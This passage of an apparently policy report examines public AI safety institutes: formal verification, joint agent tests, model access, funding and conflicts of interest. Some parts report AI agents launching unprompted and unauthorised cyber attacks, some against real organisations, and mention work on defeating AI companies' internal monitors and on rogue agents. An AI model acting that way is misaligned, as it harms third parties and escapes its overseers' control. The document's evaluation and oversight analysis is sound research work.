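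ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, but let the existing teams finish their work. Ammann became director and Dalrymple an adviser. Ammann reported that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA now has £22 million for eight projects that will try to prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

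Cancelling the competition was a good use of the additionality test. The turn to cybersecurity has a clearer drawback: it diverts new money from hospital and grid control, where a rare failure can do the most direct physical harm. Ammann hopes to return to such systems as the tools improve. Software is an easier place to start, partly because its specifications can be short.

ARIA's programme page reports no finished verified system. In the physical projects, a team led by the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. Some theory projects have closed, and others continue.

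The best evidence for the approach comes from an American defence project outside the programme. Between 2012 and 2017, the project built flight-control software with formal proofs, including software for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers failed to break it. The obstacle was the labour required to verify code. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

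AI is reducing that labour. Ammann cites a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications in three proof languages. General-purpose models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in their best language but only 27% in their worst. Another team used AI to rewrite zlib, a common compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that did not shrink files could also meet it.

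All these proofs concern conventional software, whoever wrote it. A hospital can't use them to determine how often a chatbot will give bad medical advice, because nobody has a formal specification of good advice. Testing remains the main option for such systems.

### Joint tests by public institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises, which it ran mainly to learn how to test. In the pilot, the network ran one model on two testing platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which compared tests across languages.

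*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on the third and largest exercise, in which nine members took part but the United States did not. Singapore led tests of whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%.

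The more useful findings were about how the tests were marked. Two AI judges marked the agents' work and disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, usually because the judges were too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Such errors matter for any large test, because marking 30,000 trials by hand is expensive. If a judge misses a quarter of the failures, 30,000 apparently clean trials can rule out only failure rates of 1 in 7,500 or higher.

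Faults in the tests can also look like faults in the model. In one hacking task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named the wrong file. Canadian researchers noticed that one model seemed better at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. They suspected it was merely worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi, and would become less safe as its Farsi improved.

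Singapore and South Korea then ran a smaller test of routine office work, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to email meeting notes to two companies without telling one of them that the other was considering suing it. Three models attempted 12 scenarios, ten times each. The models met most of the individual criteria for accuracy and safety, but only 15% to 58% of attempts met all of them, depending on the model and the set-up. Even an agent that meets each of ten independent criteria 93% of the time will meet all ten less than half the time.

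The Singaporean and South Korean institutes used the same scenarios, models and marking criteria but built their testing software separately. On the Singaporean scenarios, the best model completed 35 of 60 attempts without fault in Singapore's software and 21 of 60 in South Korea's. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. An institute working alone would have reported one of these figures and could not have known how much it depended on its own software.

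That model also handled data safely in all 60 attempts in Singapore's version. By the 3/*n* rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

An institute can take part in such tests without being able to run them alone. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from marking answers to designing tasks, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. An institute in that position depends on its partners to repeat a test whose result it doubts.

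The network has turned some of these lessons into voluntary written guidance. NAAIMES (2026), which uses the network's current initials, advises outside testers on how to choose a test and bring out a model's full ability. According to the AI Security Institute, it also covers how to make results comparable and what records to keep. It builds on a document from NIST, so American methods have influenced the guidance even though the United States did not take part in the third exercise.

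### Public and company work compared

Companies already publish a good deal on hallucinations and robustness, but their reports can make rare failures hard to judge.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected test results of zero or near zero reported by several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed five to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. If the tested behaviour occurs in 1% of independent attempts, it will occur at least once in about 5% of sets of five attempts and 26% of sets of 30, so the same model could score 1%, 5% or 26% depending on the method. A reported 0% is even less informative if the developer doesn't give the number of trials. The selection was too narrow to show how common any of these practices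 is.

Public tests have similar problems. In the third joint exercise's tests of fraud and leaks, human markers found at least 89% of outputs free of hallucinations. In its hacking tests, an automated analysis put the hallucination rate at 66% for one model and 76% for another. The models, tasks and methods all differed, so a buyer could not combine these results into a general hallucination rate.

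| Subject | Published company work | Published public work |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | More attention than at universities, relative to output | A secondary measure in joint tests |
| Robustness | A substantial share of safety papers | Joint tests with malicious instructions |
| Rare failures | Some near-zero results, counted in different ways | Joint tests too small to measure them |
| Formal guarantees | Few papers in the sample to July 2024 | ARIA's £59 million programme |
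| Comparable methods | Developers choose their own | Shared guidance and repeated tests |

Reducing hallucinations in ordinary use does not need a public body, because customers already push companies to do it. Improving AI's ability to find proofs does not need one either, as ARIA concluded. Universities, such as the one where Kim and colleagues work, can develop better statistics.

The strongest case for public work is for setting common rules for counting failures and running independent tests under those rules. Each company benefits from counting failures in the way that suits its own model, so buyers can't compare the results. A public institute could require every report it publishes to include the number of trials, the marking error and an upper bound on the failure rate, and have a second institute repeat the most important tests. At $100 a trial, CAISSI's $10 million a year would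 pay for only three tests of 30,000 trials, so it would have to choose a few uses where failure is especially harmful.

Hospitals and grid operators would also have to supply realistic cases, including the rare patients and faults that an average sample leaves out. A health service can more easily collect such cases than a company that sees only its own customers. Its records could show how common kidney disease is on each ward, which is the *P* that Kim and colleagues' method needs.

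Someone must also decide what failure rate is acceptable. A seller has an interest in a lenient limit, and a research institute has no special authority to set it. Ammann wants the people a system affects to have a say in its specification, and part of ARIA's programme studies how to arrange that. For a prescription checker, regulators could set the limit after hearing from patients and doctors, and a public institute could then test whether the product meets it.

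## How public institutes get access to AI models

A public institute needs access to a prescription checker's model to test whether the checker meets a limit on failures. It can ask the company for access, demand access under a law, download an open-weight model or train its own.

### Voluntary agreements

Public institutes get access to closed models mostly through voluntary agreements with the companies. On 5 May 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before and after a model's release, along with other research. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models.

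CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. NIST said the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). An MOU usually records what the parties intend to do, and courts do not normally enforce it.

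Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because testers learn little about whether a model could help build a weapon if it refuses to answer. Staff from other agencies can take part in the testing, and some of it can happen on classified systems.

NIST's announcement omits most of the terms that affect independence: how long CAISI can use a model, whether its staff can examine weights or activations, whether a company can block a report, and how much notice a company must give before it withdraws. Outsiders know that the terms for OpenAI and Anthropic changed, but not what they were before or what they are now.

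The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also depends on agreements with companies. According to its blog, it agreed to a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced on the same day as the American deals, covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience. The institute describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

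UK AISI gets more access to AI models than an ordinary customer. It tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before the model's release, and in July 2026 it described its attempts to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems. In its recruitment material, the institute promises "priority access to top models" but doesn't specify how early or extensive that access is.

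The United States has published a time limit for one kind of access. In an order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking skills. A company can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Nondisclosure rules apply to the government's access, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of models.

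Thirty days is enough for some tests but not for others, and it is too short for a long interpretability project. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 a day. If an AI agent needs four hours for each trial, the work adds up to 120,000 hours, and about 167 agents would have to run day and night for the whole period. An institute with enough computing power could do this, but it would have no time to start again if it found a fault in the test.

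CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are advanced enough to be covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, because the agency both sets the standard and applies it. It recommends that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors.

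Those centres don't need AI companies' money, so the proposal would help with commercial independence. It would do less for political independence, because the NSA is part of the Department of Defense.

A company that disliked an institute's report could presumably end a voluntary agreement without breaking any law. But it might look as if it had something to hide, and it might annoy a government that buys its products or could regulate them. The American deals came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering clearance of new models before release. If companies cooperate partly to avoid compulsion, they have less reason to cooperate when a government rules compulsion out, as the June order partly did.

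British ministers have not ruled out going beyond voluntary commitments. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked whether such commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told another committee later that month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This does not commit the government to act, but companies may prefer to stay on good terms with UK AISI while ministers consider their options.

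### Legal powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole.

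For such an evaluation, the Commission can demand access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, or by further technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, which might let a national institute with the right skills examine a model it could not have accessed alone.

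The European Commission can fine a company that refuses it access to a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of these models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand access and impose fines have applied only since 2 August 2026. It is too early to know how companies will respond to these powers or how courts will treat a company that objects.

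These powers are meant for enforcing a law, and they suit open-ended research poorly. A scientist who wanted to study how a model represents time would have trouble showing that the work was relevant to compliance. The Act also generally exempts research and testing that companies do before putting a model on the market, so the AI Office will usually get access later than UK AISI does under a good voluntary agreement.

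The right to see information about a model does not include the right to publish it. EU officials have to protect trade secrets and source code, so the AI Office could learn exactly what is wrong with a model and still have to leave the most persuasive evidence out of its public account.

Voluntary access may also reveal more. A company under compulsion may give the office only what it asked for, whereas a friendly engineer might mention a problem nobody had thought to ask about. But the engineer's employer can stop the conversation at any time. The two approaches could work together, with officials rarely using the legal power and companies cooperating more readily because it exists.

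### Open-weight models

An institute can download an open-weight model, keep it for years, and retrain it or study its internal workings without consulting the company that made it. Other researchers can then repeat the work on exactly the same model. That is hard to do with closed models, which companies update and eventually retire.

The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, at least in hacking skills. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

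A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. UK AISI has found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months. If the doubling time is four months, a closed model with a four-month lead can handle tasks twice as long, and one with a seven-month lead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long (2^(7/4)).

Open-weight models are best for studying what criminals could already do with a model that no company can switch off, whether a method such as a probe works at all, and whether a safeguard survives retraining. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose training data had been filtered to exclude dangerous biology. Filtering worked without doing much damage to the models' other abilities, but the effect did not necessarily survive further training. The institute would have needed the company's permission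 to retrain a closed model.

For other questions, open-weight models are only a rough substitute. An institute can't use them to find out whether Anthropic's monitors work, or why Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. If a hospital buys a prescription checker that runs on a closed model, testing an open-weight model of similar ability won't show how often the checker fails, because the two may fail on different patients.

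The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies. If the leading Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, institutes would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would become more outdated every month.

### Training a public model

An institute that trains its own model can examine everything, including the training data and the versions saved during training. The cost depends on how closely the institute wants its model to match the best commercial models.

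CFG estimates that its CERN for AI would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is more than €10 billion a year, over a hundred times UK AISI's budget. According to CFG, in early 2025 the EU would invest at most €400 million in the computing power of any one of its "AI factories", enough to buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips. OpenAI was then building clusters of more than 100,000. At the same price of €80,000 per chip, 100,000 chips would cost about €8 billion, excluding several years of electricity and staff.

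Switzerland has shown that public institutions can build a smaller model for far less. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for training at

6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens) = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

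The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. By this estimate, Apertus falls slightly below this threshold.

The Swiss team released Apertus's weights and training code, documented its training data and made it possible for others to reconstruct that data. If Apertus states something false about a medicine, a researcher can search the training text for the source of the mistake. She can also compare saved versions of the model to find out when a behavior first appeared. Most open-weight models don't allow this, because their developers keep the training data private. But Apertus is well behind the most capable models, so researchers can't use it to learn what those models might do to a company's network.

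Owning the model also creates a conflict of interest. A laboratory that had spent €25 billion on data centres would be reluctant to report that its main model was unreliable, especially if, as CFG suggests, it earned money by licensing its technology. A CERN for AI would therefore also need outside testers, with better terms of access than companies usually offer.

| Route | What testers can examine | When they can start | Who can stop them | Freedom to publish |
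|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Varies, and can include versions without safeguards | Often before release | The company or the government | Terms mostly unknown |
| EU AI Act | Documents, the model through an API, source code | Usually after release | A court, if the company objects successfully | Limited by trade secrets |
| Open weights | Weights and activations | On release | Nobody, once they have a copy | No company veto |
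| Own model | Everything, including training data | During training | Whoever pays for the laboratory | No company veto, but a stake in the result |

### Whether dependence softens findings

An institute that needs a company's goodwill might judge that company's models leniently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this choice in the summer of 2026, when its own cyber test went wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July. AI agents in the test had taken action against real people and organisations.

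Anthropic and OpenAI give UK AISI access to their models voluntarily, but the institute still named Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it reported unprompted cyber attacks by AI agents. It counted 19 instances and was not aware of any real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In October it followed up with a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

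Publishing the finding is evidence of independence, but the institute might not have been able to keep the incident quiet. Suppose an observer thinks an institute is equally likely to be independent or timid. An independent institute would publish such a finding 90% of the time. A timid one might do so 60% of the time, because the incident affected outsiders and the story could leak. Publication would then raise the chance that the institute is independent from 50% to only 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). If nobody else knew about a bad result, and a timid institute would publish it only 20% of the time, publication would raise the chance to 82%.

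By that reasoning, a less dramatic report from September 2026 may be better evidence. UK AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. No outsider had suffered an attack, so the institute could have withheld this finding with much less risk of being found out.

Anthropic does not seem to have retaliated. The company wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 4 December that it greatly valued its work with UK AISI. It was unlikely to tell MPs anything else, but the letter suggests that the partnership survived.

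Anthropic wrote that letter to explain why it was withholding evidence from a different evaluation. In that evaluation, METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described METR's access as "employee-like" and argued that outside experts should see what the company could not safely publish, such as details of its computing power and training.

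In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

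METR does not seem to have gone easy on Anthropic in its conclusions, but readers lost the means to judge whether they were right. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

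The redactions may have had more to do with the subject than with embarrassment. Earlier in the year, METR studied the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Rivals would presumably pay more attention to how Anthropic speeds up its research than to a study of rogue agents. But a company might also cite concern about rivals to hide something embarrassing, and a reader who hasn't seen the removed evidence can't tell the difference.

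METR is not a public institute, and it has accepted free model access and tokens from AI companies. The House of Commons business committee is a public body, but Anthropic refused its request for METR's full report. White (2026) gave the company's refusal in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, while accepting that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied that day in a letter with the same title. He accepted the case against publication but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

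UK AISI ran the models on its own systems, so it had first-hand records of what they did. METR examined Anthropic much more closely, but it worked from the company's internal data and had to let the company decide what to remove. An institute that asks for deeper access should expect companies to ask for more control over its reports.

Neither case can show which findings an institute chose not to publish, or which tests it avoided to keep a company happy. The American centre's 40 or more evaluations could offer evidence, but the centre has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. Outsiders cannot compare the results it released with those it withheld.

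METR partly solved the problem of confidential evidence by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A public institute could make publishing a similar table a condition of every agreement, listing each test it ran, the company involved and any cuts the company requested. The table would reveal few commercial secrets, so if a company refused even this, the public would have reason to question the rest of the agreement.

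## Who pays for public research and who staffs it

An institute can insist on that kind of openness more easily if it needs the company's models but not its money. Taxpayers cover the running costs of both the British and American institutes. But companies now contribute to research connected to the institutes, mostly by providing computing power, and compete with the institutes for the same few specialists.

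### What the institutes cost

Published figures for CAISSI's budget differ more than fivefold. The Associated Press put it at $10 million a year in its story for ABC News. In *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, Cummings (2026) put it at $55 million for 2026 and called that the largest allocation in the centre's history.

The lower figure is correct. A statement accompanying the 2026 spending act told agencies how to divide their money. It set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement science at NIST, and "up to $10,000,000" for work through the centre, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The act's text, on the website Bill Sponsor, gives the statement the same effect as one from a committee of both chambers.

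Cummings's own breakdown has $10 million for the centre and $45 million for other NIST research, so most of the headline figure is for the centre's parent agency rather than the centre itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations read the numbers the same way in a letter to Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The $55 million is a minimum but the centre's $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could spend less on the centre and still follow the instructions.

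For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) proposes up to $15 million. Part of that would fund a new grant programme for secure AI chips and ways to verify their location, so little of the increase might go to the centre's testers. The bill that would put CAISSI into law authorises $20 million a year, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and then withdrew it, according to Roll Call. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, as FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports.

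The American financial year began in October, but the 2027 budget was still unsettled in mid-November. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) gave 11 December as the deadline. A centre that learns its budget two months into the year will find it hard to promise a researcher five years of funding.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts government funding for UK AISI at £360 million, or about $480 million. The Associated Press comparison implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year, or £60 million at the same exchange rate. The two figures are compatible if the £360 million covers about six years.

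| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | CAISSI in 2026 |
| At least $55 million | AI research and measurement across NIST in 2026 |
| Up to $15 million | House committee's proposal for CAISSI in 2027, including chip grants |
| $20 million a year | Spending the CAISSI bill would permit from 2027 to 2032 |
| About £60 million a year | UK AISI, estimated from the Associated Press comparison |
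| £360 million | Government money behind UK AISI, probably over several years |

Companies sometimes lobby for these budgets. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, and the business software company Workday signed the April letter. This lobbying gives a company no control over how the centre spends the money. It may even be good for testing, although a company that prefers voluntary tests to regulation has an interest in making the voluntary tester look adequate.

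### Company money in the Alignment Project

Companies fund public research more directly through UK AISI's grants to outside researchers. AISI lists 16 funders of the Alignment Project, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as charities, investors, and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

The list does not include how much each funder gave. OpenAI announced its own contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which would be a fifth of the £27 million awarded in the first round if all of it went into that round. Some of the support is cloud computing and credits for commercial models. Private funders also offer investment to researchers who want to turn their ideas into companies.

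The grants seem fairly safe from donors' influence. A mathematician funded to prove a theorem about training has little opportunity to favour OpenAI, and OpenAI would gain little if she did. UK AISI itself is in a more awkward position because it both tests OpenAI's models and raises money from OpenAI. The staff who decide how to word a critical report may work near colleagues who hope for another donation. If UK AISI published the amount each donor gave, outsiders could at least see how much money it stands to lose.

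### A laboratory with more company resources than public money

In October 2026, the British government announced a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government has promised £100 million of public money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

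At face value, companies would supply up to two-thirds of the £300 million. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will also help, but the government gave no figure for their contributions. The government calls the laboratory an independent non-profit organisation. By the government's figures, the laboratory would not be mainly publicly funded, so it would not count as a public research institute.

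This matters less than it would at UK AISI, because the laboratory's main job is to find outbreaks and help develop medicines rather than judge its sponsors' products. A vaccine's effectiveness can be judged without considering which model helped design it. But the laboratory will also study biological risks that AI makes worse and help the medicines regulator work out how to regulate AI-designed drugs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious interest in both subjects.

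The laboratory will have a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities. The government has not yet said who will sit on it, or whether members with ties to a sponsor will have to leave the room when the committee discusses that sponsor.

### What a pound of credits is worth

Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies are contributing credits rather than cash. The laboratory can spend each credit only with the company that issued it, at prices that company sets. If OpenAI doubled its prices, the same £100 million would buy half as much work.

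Credits for using a company's AI model can reasonably be valued in several ways. Suppose a team uses credits with a list price of £10 million to search for new antibiotics. Running the model might cost the company £3 million. The team might have been willing to pay £4 million in cash, because it could have done some of the work with a free open-weight model. If the company withdrew the credits halfway through, moving the project to another model might cost £6 million.

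The £3 million is what the company gave up, and the £4 million is what the team gained. The £6 million is the best guide to dependence, because it measures how much the company could hurt the project by leaving. The £10 million list price is the best of the four figures for publicity but the least informative.

The companies' share of the biosecurity laboratory depends heavily on this choice. If a pound of company support is worth *v* pounds in cash, and the companies provide the full £200 million, their share is

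200*v* / (100 + 200*v*).

| Cash value of £1 of company support | Company contribution | Company share |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £200 million | 67% |
| 50p | £100 million | 50% |
| 25p | £50 million | 33% |
| 10p | £20 million | 17% |

The laboratory would run mainly on public money only if the companies' support were worth less than half its stated value. That is possible, particularly if the laboratory cannot use all the credits, but the government has not published how it values the support or what period the credits cover.

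A low cash value for the credits would not make the laboratory independent, because researchers who build their methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch to another. The laboratory could reduce this risk by regularly testing its methods on a second model and keeping enough cash to finish its most important projects without the donors.

Public computing avoids much of the problem. The UK government has offered a separate Fundamental AI Research Lab up to £40 million over six years, plus time on the publicly owned AI Research Resource. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has since announced up to £60 million for two university-led laboratories, one of which will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. No AI company could cut off the researchers' computers under either arrangement, but the researchers still wouldn't have access to the inside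 of a closed commercial model.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in AI data centres, has also offered computing power. Stan reports that the company pledged $250 million worth to British AI safety research in October 2026, the same month ministers announced £120 million for UK AISI. Researchers could use it to run any open-weight model, which makes it more flexible than credits for one company's products. Nvidia still has a stake in the results, since a finding that slowed the growth of AI would slow its sales.

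### What sponsorship does to results

Nobody has good measurements of how company money affects AI safety research. Medical researchers have debated the same question in their own field for decades, and they have much better data.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. The reviewers combined evidence from 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They calculated risk ratios, which show how many times more common an outcome was in the company-sponsored studies.

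| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not rated in the summary |

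If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of 100 company-sponsored studies did. The evidence on harms is inconclusive, because the interval runs from a third fewer favourable results to nearly three times as many.

The sponsored studies were as good as the others on most standard measures of method, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias came from something the standard measures don't detect. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival or leave a disappointing study unpublished.

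Expert reviewers may miss a sponsor's influence on AI research. They can check whether a team ran a test correctly, but may never learn which tests the team decided not to run.

There are good reasons not to apply the 1.27 figure to AI. The companies in these studies sponsored research on their own products, whereas most Alignment Project grants fund work with no product to favour. The review's comparison is also observational. Companies may pay for trials of their most promising drugs, which would produce more favourable results even if the researchers were perfectly honest. Finally, the review covers papers only up to 2015, and rules on registering and reporting trials may have changed the pattern since then.

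A sponsor's preferences could influence the results of AI tests more than those of drug trials, because AI testers have much more freedom to choose the tasks, the number of attempts and how answers are marked. Drug trials usually have to follow a protocol and measure an agreed outcome, such as deaths or blood pressure.

Mixed funding seems to weaken the pattern without removing it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials funded only by companies (92%) and in 85 of 106 funded jointly by companies and others (80%). Joint funding is closer to the biosecurity laboratory's position. However, the most cited trials are a skewed sample, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works.

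Two other reviews look like exceptions. In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal research on cholesterol-lowering drugs, the drugs looked more effective in studies without company money. Yet 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. Chance could explain that gap, though it fits the Cochrane finding that the conclusions of sponsored studies can be more favourable than their results.

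*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined trials of ingredients such as probiotics in infant formula, and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But positive conclusions were 1.26 times as common in industry trials (32 of 40) as in non-industry trials (seven of 11), almost the same ratio as in the much larger Cochrane review. With only 11 non-industry trials, the review could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

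The mismatch between results and conclusions may be the most useful lesson for AI. An institute that takes company money could publish its raw scores and have people with no stake in the sponsor write the summary, though this would not help with tests the institute never ran.

### Pay and movement between employers

Public institutes pay technical staff much less than AI companies do. In 2025, UK AISI advertised salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 (about $193,000 at the top). Anthropic advertised salaries for interpretability researchers that year starting above $300,000, before any shares. In the United States, ordinary federal pay scales stop just below $200,000.

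Closing the gap would be expensive. An extra £150,000 for each of 100 researchers would cost UK AISI £15 million a year, a quarter of its estimated budget and about as much as it set aside for grants. At CAISI, an extra $200,000 each for 30 people would use up $6 million of the $10 million. The bill to put the centre into law also caps the number of "critical technical experts" it may hire. Obernolte tried to remove the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

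UK AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind despite lower pay, helped by priority access to leading models, plenty of computing power and the chance to influence government. CAISI has lost staff and has no permanent director, so the head of NIST is doing both jobs.

People also move from institutes to companies, and they may bring better testing habits with them. Kola Ayonrinde, for example, took up an Anthropic fellowship.

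They also give a tester a reason to think about her next employer. Suppose she sees a 30% chance that a company will one day offer her a job worth £400,000 more over four years than her present one. If she thinks a harsh report would cut that chance to 20%, writing it costs her £40,000 on average. She has this incentive even if nobody offers her a bribe or mentions the job. But a company may want to hire the person who found its worst bug, which would give her a reason to be thorough. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the finding embarrassed the company in public or helped it in private.

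### The conflict-of-interest rules in force

Section 208 of the US federal criminal code forbids officials to take part in specific matters that affect their own financial interests, unless they get a waiver. The ban also covers matters affecting a company with which an official is negotiating a job. Publicly traded shares worth up to $15,000 in a party to the matter are exempt. A former OpenAI engineer who still held unlisted shares in the company would therefore probably have to sell them or stay out of tests of OpenAI's models.

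A separate federal ethics rule covers former employers. For a year after leaving a company, an official should normally stay out of matters in which the company is a party if a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality. The agency can make an exception, and a small centre has a strong reason to make one when it needs the only person who understands a model.

The rules are looser when officials leave. They can never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they worked on, and senior officials must wait a year before lobbying their old agency, but they can take a job at that company. A CAISI researcher could test a company's model in June and start work there in July, provided she stopped working on the test once she began discussing a job.

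British officials have to declare their interests. The government's Business Appointment Rules can require them to get approval for a new job for up to two years after they leave, and can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. These employment rules carry no criminal penalties, so a determined company and a departing official may be able to ignore them with few consequences. EU rules are stricter. Officials must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and their institution can forbid one that conflicts with their work during their last three years of service.

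### Pooled funds and levies

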